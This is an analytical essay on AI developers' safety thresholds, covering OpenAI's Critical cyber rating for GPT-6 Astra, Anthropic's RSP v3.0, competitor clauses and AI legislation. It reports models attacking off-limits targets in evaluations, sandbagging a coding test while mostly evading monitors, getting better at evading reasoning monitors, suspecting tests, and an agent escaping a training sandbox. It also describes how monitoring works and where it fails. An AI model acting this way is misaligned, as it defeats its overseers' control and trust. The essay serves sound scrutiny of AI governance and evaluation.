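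A refusal rate of 91.5% would be poor protection on its own, so much depends on the other safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through within eight attempts (1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI ran this test without the blocking software, so these figures don't measure how often an attacker would defeat the whole system.

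Four outside companies tested the full system and found no jailbreaks serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search, which had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing.

The restrictions on access made a larger difference than one would expect from the refusal figures. When asked to write demonstration exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous, Astra completed 2.4% of requests with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The public version therefore has the ability but withholds it from most users, so an attacker could gain much more by taking over a trusted account than by opening a new one. For this reason, OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

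These limits also affect defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* noted that the restrictions would stop some legitimate security work, and that OpenAI had warned of interruptions to tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that the capabilities would help defenders fix serious weaknesses but, without safeguards, could make attackers more effective.

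### Safeguards against unauthorised actions

OpenAI's internal monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers (inference is running a model, not training it). The monitors therefore use about one-sixth of the combined total, and a smaller share of all OpenAI's compute, since some of it isn't monitored this way. Constantin overstated the share by describing it as a fifth of the machine.

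When customers use Astra, a similar system reads the model's reasoning and actions as it works, and can pause or end a task. The system runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. It also cannot automatically pause some requests from software developers, because it cannot link them into one sequence.

OpenAI's main evidence that Astra would stay within its limits came from a test that gave models nearly impossible hacking tasks with a tempting but off-limits target nearby. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked this target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did.

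The UK AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result in a different simulation. When the instructions for a difficult hacking exercise didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled it out, Astra still did so in two of 500. The model often suspected, correctly, that the environment was simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced its behaviour. Even so, an outside tester had found a kind of failure that OpenAI's own test missed. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that an absence of failures in these tests did not establish that the model was reliable elsewhere.

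Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception over three days. It saw little bad behaviour, but in 41% of samples at one high-effort setting, Astra's output mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers told it to do badly on a coding test without being caught, the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring flagged 2.1% of cases. OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it gave no value for the limit.

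### Whether the gates worked

The Critical tier is supposed to require safeguards during development, but OpenAI did not know that Astra might be in the tier until it had a model to test. It then had to strengthen security for weights that already existed and had been less well protected in July. An earlier warning level, or a rule applying Critical security to any model expected to be much better at hacking than the last one, might have avoided this. GPT-5.6 Sol was already rated High, so OpenAI knew that Critical was the next tier.

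The framework also required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. On 7 August, OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new requirements. This was consistent with the rule if the new requirements counted as the missing Critical standard, or if the rule took effect only when OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September. The later date would be hard to defend, because OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology without definitive evidence, and the same caution would have put the Critical rule into effect in August. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the framework, because it contained no Critical standard to compare with the new requirements.

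The two-week halt is weak evidence that the tier can stop training. In August, OpenAI presented the slowdown as a response to both the Hugging Face incident and the warning about Astra, but on 1 September it linked the two-week halt only to the incident. The hold on larger runs lasted longer, while OpenAI set new safety and security requirements for training. The clearest effects of the tier itself were the pauses announced on 7 August, the extension of monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, and the limits on access at release. These measures have real commercial drawbacks, and OpenAI accepted them before any known harm from Astra.

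OpenAI also wrote the requirements, built the safeguards and judged them sufficient in less than four weeks. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and its leadership decided. The detailed report behind the decision is confidential, partly because it could help attackers. OpenAI had been improving its protections since February, when it released its first High model for cybersecurity, so the short timetable doesn't prove that the safeguards were inadequate. But its published standard, "sufficiently minimize", set no measurable target that Astra could have failed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised this gap in 2025 and expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones.

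Some politicians wanted stronger control from outside the company. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) described growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents involving several developers. OpenAI has since given outsiders a larger role, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire beginning independent assessments inside the company in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These began more than two months after Astra's release, so they could not have influenced the decision to release it.

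### Measuring a cyber tier in deaths or dollars

OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold describes a skill and does not mention deaths or money, although the company's general definition of severe harm requires thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI connects the two through scenarios in Astra's system card: a self-spreading exploit in a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". Only the last gives a scale of damage, and it could fall far short of the $200 billion in the company's own definition. A $5 billion loss, for example, would be one-fortieth of that amount, though it would exceed the $1 billion threshold in California's law and in the framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators.

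Past cyberattacks have also fallen well short of that level of harm. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage, and no known cyberattack has killed thousands of people. A larger attack is plausible because one flaw can affect millions of computers. Deaths are harder to predict because they depend, for example, on how long a power cut lasts and whether hospitals have working generators.

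A developer could use the same calculation for cyberattacks as for biological weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raised the yearly chance of a $200 billion attack from 0.1% to 0.3%. That would add $400 million a year in expected damage, equivalent to about 31 deaths at the $13 million per death that US transport officials use. But a model like Astra also helps defenders find and fix flaws. If they fixed enough flaws before attackers could use them, the chance of such an attack could fall below 0.1%, and the model would reduce the expected damage. OpenAI has published no estimate of either effect for Astra, so readers cannot tell from its Critical rating how much damage it would cause without safeguards.

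Using the label "Critical" for both cyber and biological models can therefore mislead. In biology, OpenAI's concern at this tier is a possible epidemic with millions of deaths. A cyberattack could be disastrous, but people can usually repair software and restore data from backups. Releasing a Critical cyber model with restrictions after four weeks may be reasonable, but it would be a poor precedent for a Critical biological model.

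### The promised revision and GPT-6.2 Astra

In August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. It does not appear to have published the revised framework by early December.

OpenAI has since published more about its safeguards. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarised an account from 18 November. OpenAI now trains models in environments with no internet connection, automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35-second capability makes stopping faster but doesn't help staff notice a problem or decide to act.

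The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again includes evaluations for the Critical cyber threshold. A lower classification than GPT-6 Astra's would be surprising, because the new model completed all 12 of the UK institute's tests on the hardened network. According to passages of the card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

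## Whether thresholds hold when competitors or the rules change

A developer that holds back a model may lose customers and researchers to a rival that doesn't. The developer can also rewrite its tiers, since it wrote them. How well a threshold holds under competition depends partly on whether it limits the total risk or only the risk the developer adds.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold limits the level of risk, whatever anyone else does. A relative threshold limits marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. That amount depends on the baseline, which may be fixed (such as the tools available in 2021) or may rise as competitors release better models.

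Several AI models can together exceed a risk limit that none of them exceeds alone. In the worked example above, five groups a year attempted a biological attack, a successful attack killed 1,000 people, and the limit was one added death a year. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five developers release models one after another, and each model raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points over what the earlier models allowed. Each model then adds 5 × 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.5 expected deaths a year, which is within the limit, so every developer can approve its own release. But the combined total passes the limit with the third release and reaches 2.5 expected deaths a year with the fifth.

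An absolute limit would stop the third developer, even though its model adds no more risk than the first developer's. A regulator could instead divide the limit in advance, as aviation regulators did for different types of failure. Each developer would then have an allowance of 0.2 deaths a year, and none of the five models would pass. But the regulator would need to know roughly how many developers to expect, and a company cannot impose such shares on its rivals.

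Risks from different models can also overlap. Suppose all five developers offer equally capable models without safeguards, and access to any one of them raises an attack's chance of success from 1% to 2%, which adds 50 deaths a year. If one developer adds safeguards that remove 90% of the uplift, attackers can switch to another model, and the 50 deaths remain. If all five add them, the added deaths fall to 5 a year. Without safeguards, each developer can truthfully say that its own model makes almost no difference, although the five together add 50 deaths a year.

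A company can lower the total risk of accidents even if its rivals don't follow its example. If each of five companies had an independent 2% chance each year of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one did would be 9.6%. If one company halved its own chance, the total would fall to 8.7%. Careless rivals are therefore a better excuse for weak safeguards against misuse than for weak control of a company's own models.

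### Anthropic's 2026 restructuring

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set an absolute standard, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that standard and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever other companies do. It thinks the recommendations would keep catastrophic risks reliably low if every leading developer followed them, but it doesn't promise to follow them alone.

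Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its plans for itself differ most at the higher tiers. For models that could help a well-funded team create new weapons, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4. For its own models, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use. ASL-3 covers the filters, access controls and security measures that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its industry recommendations but doesn't guarantee it.

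Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

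In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. It had hoped that reaching one would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models approached the thresholds without clearly passing them, and its uncertainty weakened its public case. US politics had meanwhile moved towards competitiveness and growth, and RAND described its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

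Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report another reason, which concerns incentives. Under the old policy, a company that declared its model had reached a higher tier might have to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work. This gave the company a reason not to make the declaration, which could mislead outsiders about the risk.

The overlap example supports the collective-action argument because one developer's safeguards changed nothing in it. But the argument assumes that the company considering a pause is more careful than its rivals. Every developer can believe that about itself, and if all five do, none pauses. The argument also assumes that a pause would last long enough for the company to lose its influence. The effects of a six-week delay would be very different from those of a two-year delay, and Anthropic does not estimate either.

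### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic retained some promises to delay its models, but made them conditional on its competitors. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated research.

If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it promises to delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument about their own, it promises to delay until it at least matches their risk reduction. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any better safeguard a rival has introduced, provided the safeguard would cost Anthropic no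 more than it cost the rival, but it doesn't necessarily promise to delay a model while it does so.

These conditions leave a large gap. A model that can help design a new pathogen but cannot automate AI research triggers neither promise to delay. One of the promises also applies only if Anthropic can show that all its competitors have contained the risk, so it doesn't apply if one of five has not. The company writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

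Anthropic has added some reporting and approval requirements to compensate. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it assesses the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explains why the benefits justify that risk. If the company thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own marginal contribution is small, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must also approve the report.

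Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It is reasonable to include models with downloadable weights in this baseline, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The risks from a rival's online service are avoidable, since the rival could add filters or a government could require them. METR's template likewise relaxes its security requirement only when anyone can already download a stronger model.

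### How critics responded

Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) but wrote in their own names, at first reacted quite negatively. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have prompted governments to act. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report while defending the release would not, they thought, have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding transparency.

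Some critics were less worried than others because they had never thought a pause likely. Anthropic's policy had also always contained an exception. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, it widened the exception to any case where another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

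Some people complained that Anthropic had let its promise appear more binding than it was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published on the day of the change that gives its author's personal views, concedes part of this. It says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was giving up its freedom to change course.

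Williams and Freund eventually came to a more positive view. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the exception, and that using the exception would have encouraged it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred that it drop the promise openly. They also credited Anthropic with keeping all its existing safeguards and reporting on models it uses only internally. Still, they pointed out that it sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. They added that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

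Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but the change weakens the word "unacceptable", because Anthropic can now report that the risk is too high and go ahead anyway. This fits poorly with its promise at Seoul to stop if safeguards couldn't keep the risk below its threshold. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text let each company define its own thresholds, and that a threshold may take other developers into account. But the promise would then restrain a company less when its competitors were more reckless.

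### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a narrower exception. OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for a particular danger if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

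The condition about overall risk would be easy to meet when risks overlap. In the example with five equal models, once one unprotected model has added 50 deaths a year, weakening the safeguards on another adds very few. The main limit is then the requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's. This requirement prevents two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other in turn, but it lets every company weaken its safeguards until they are only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer. If that developer's safeguards removed 20% of the uplift, OpenAI could meet the requirement with safeguards that removed 25%.

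Google DeepMind's exception was broader. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, described the company's safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The framework set no procedure for deciding whether to adopt them.

These exceptions apply to the safeguards and leave the tier unchanged. Google, Meta and OpenAI all use fixed baselines, so a rival's release cannot by itself move a model out of a tier. A company could still weaken its safeguards while acknowledging that its model is in the tier. That is more honest than redefining the tier, because outsiders can see that the danger hasn't changed.

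### Do developers revise thresholds as models approach them?

A more damaging charge is that companies move their thresholds when a model gets close to reaching them. The table below lists the main changes Anthropic and OpenAI have made. A change counts as loosening if it removes a duty or makes a tier harder to reach, whatever the company called it.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops requiring stronger safeguards for models that can copy themselves and survive, and only runs more tests | Loosening |
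| October 2024 | Anthropic extends the longest gap between full assessments from three months to six | Loosening |
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for models that speed up AI research | Tightening |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tightening |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define tests for the next safety level before its models reach it | Loosening |
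| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion and nuclear risks and adds its competitor clause | Loosening |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Loosening |
| February 2026 | Anthropic ends its implied promise to pause, makes SL4 an industry recommendation, and removes its lower threshold for automated research | Loosening |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic specifies that its research threshold means double the progress in AI capabilities, not double the productivity of researchers | Clarification that adopts the harder reading |
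| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic lets its trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightening |
| May 2026 | Anthropic requires a model in the novel-weapons tier to substitute for a rare specialist | Loosening, though Anthropic's stated aim was to match the threat better |
| July 2026 | Anthropic specifies that AI tools which only offset a slowdown do not meet the research threshold | Clarification that excludes a disputed case |
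| July 2026 | Anthropic gives full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Loosening |

Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as its latest on 2 December.

Three of these changes came soon before or after the release of a model they affected. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. It argued that the main danger at this tier was many people using an unprotected model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of a few employees. That reason is sensible, but it was just as true before the standard was about to apply.

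The research threshold is a clearer case. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, which covered models able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the higher one. If a model had passed the lower threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic was already publishing reports on that risk voluntarily, so the public lost less information than the change suggests, but the lower threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to provide that explanation.

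Anthropic also reworded its novel-weapons tier a few weeks before it placed Claude Mythos 5 below it.

The timing alone doesn't show bad faith, because people discover that a definition is vague when they have to apply it, and that happens when a model is close to a threshold. Anthropic has also admitted mistakes that outsiders couldn't easily have found. In 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests, explaining that the shorter one had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

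Companies have also sometimes applied their thresholds as written. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in its Critical cyber tier under a definition it had written more than a year earlier. Thresholds generally held when the company could afford the safeguards. Anthropic described ASL-3 as achievable at reasonable cost, while the requirements it made conditional were SL4 security and pauses of unknown length. The charge is therefore partly right, but the cost of compliance seems to explain the record better than how close a model is to the threshold.

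A developer that revises a threshold could make the change easier to judge by classifying its next model under both the old and new wording and publishing both results. The change would look like a real clarification if the results matched, and otherwise readers could see what the company had gained from it.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and their safeguards against them. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. New York's amended RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with penalties of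 up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws require a company to keep the promises in its current framework, but they don't stop it from weakening them. A developer can raise a threshold and still comply if it publishes its reasons. The duty to follow the framework may also encourage vague wording, because a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is hard to violate. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a Frontier Compliance Framework that is separate from its better-known scaling policy, so it could abandon a promise in the scaling policy without necessarily breaching its legally required framework. However, SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which could cover claims made outside that framework.

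The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must also send the Commission's AI Office unredacted copies of their framework and any updates within five business days.

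Under all of these laws, the developer still sets the tier by choosing the capability at which it must act. The casualty figures in SB 53 and the RAISE Act determine which risks a framework must cover, and the AI Act's compute threshold helps determine which models come under its strictest rules. The EU comes closest to outside control, since the Commission could find that a company's tiers fail to keep risk acceptable and demand changes. But the Commission would be judging a threshold that the company had proposed, with no official figure to compare it with.

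### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

A threshold shared by all developers would remove much of the competitive pressure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. Developers would promise not to go beyond a limit until they understood their models' behaviour and had better tools to monitor it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that OpenAI had published a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and scores below 0.8 for its latest models. (Perplexity as textbooks define it cannot be below 1, so OpenAI must have used a different scale.)

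Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, developed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and said these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They proposed that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

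Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a rule that stopped every developer until it could monitor its models would be a real constraint. But if each company decides for itself when its monitoring is good enough, the proposal adds little to companies' existing frameworks.

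A perplexity threshold would have much the same strengths and weaknesses as a compute threshold. Companies could compare a single number if they all used the same text and none had trained on it. But perplexity measures general ability, so two models with equal scores could differ greatly in how much they know about pathogens. Later training and better tools can also make a model more dangerous without making it better at predicting text. Nobody has estimated how many deaths to expect at a score of 0.75 instead of 0.8, so a limit on perplexity would need a separate justification.

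OpenAI's recent experience shows why it wants common rules. The company said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) was less sympathetic, and jokingly implied that Altman was in a position to do something about the pace himself.

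### Amodei's proposal for legislation

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published a proposal on 30 November, but wanted the limits set in law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

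This goes further than Anthropic's position earlier in the year. In June, the company proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests. Amodei wanted mandatory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology contrasted Anthropic's proposal with one from OpenAI in the same period, under which the evaluator could not block a release. It also warned that policymakers would have to build much of what OpenAI's plan depended on, including the threshold definitions. The power to block training would raise the same difficulty, since officials would need a standard for what is too risky.

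Anthropic has begun to act on some of these principles on its own. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that this wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes requiring by law. The gap is what one would expect from the collective-action argument, because waiting puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals must wait too. The training delay shows that a leading company can stop for weeks without a legal requirement, though it doesn't show whether one would stop for a year.

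*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to the strategy behind the proposal. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will draw other companies into a "race to the top", and argues that this works best if Anthropic leads. Mowshowitz replies that racing to stay ahead also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". But Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. Politics may be a larger obstacle. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

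*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three congressional proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and officials could limit how fast a company's models improve.

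Of these, the SAFE AI Act would do the most to shift the choice of thresholds from companies to the government, although its standards do not exist yet. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. A US law would also leave part of the collective-action problem unsolved, because developers abroad could continue without the same limits. Amodei's September plan therefore included both coordination with China on safety and continued export controls.
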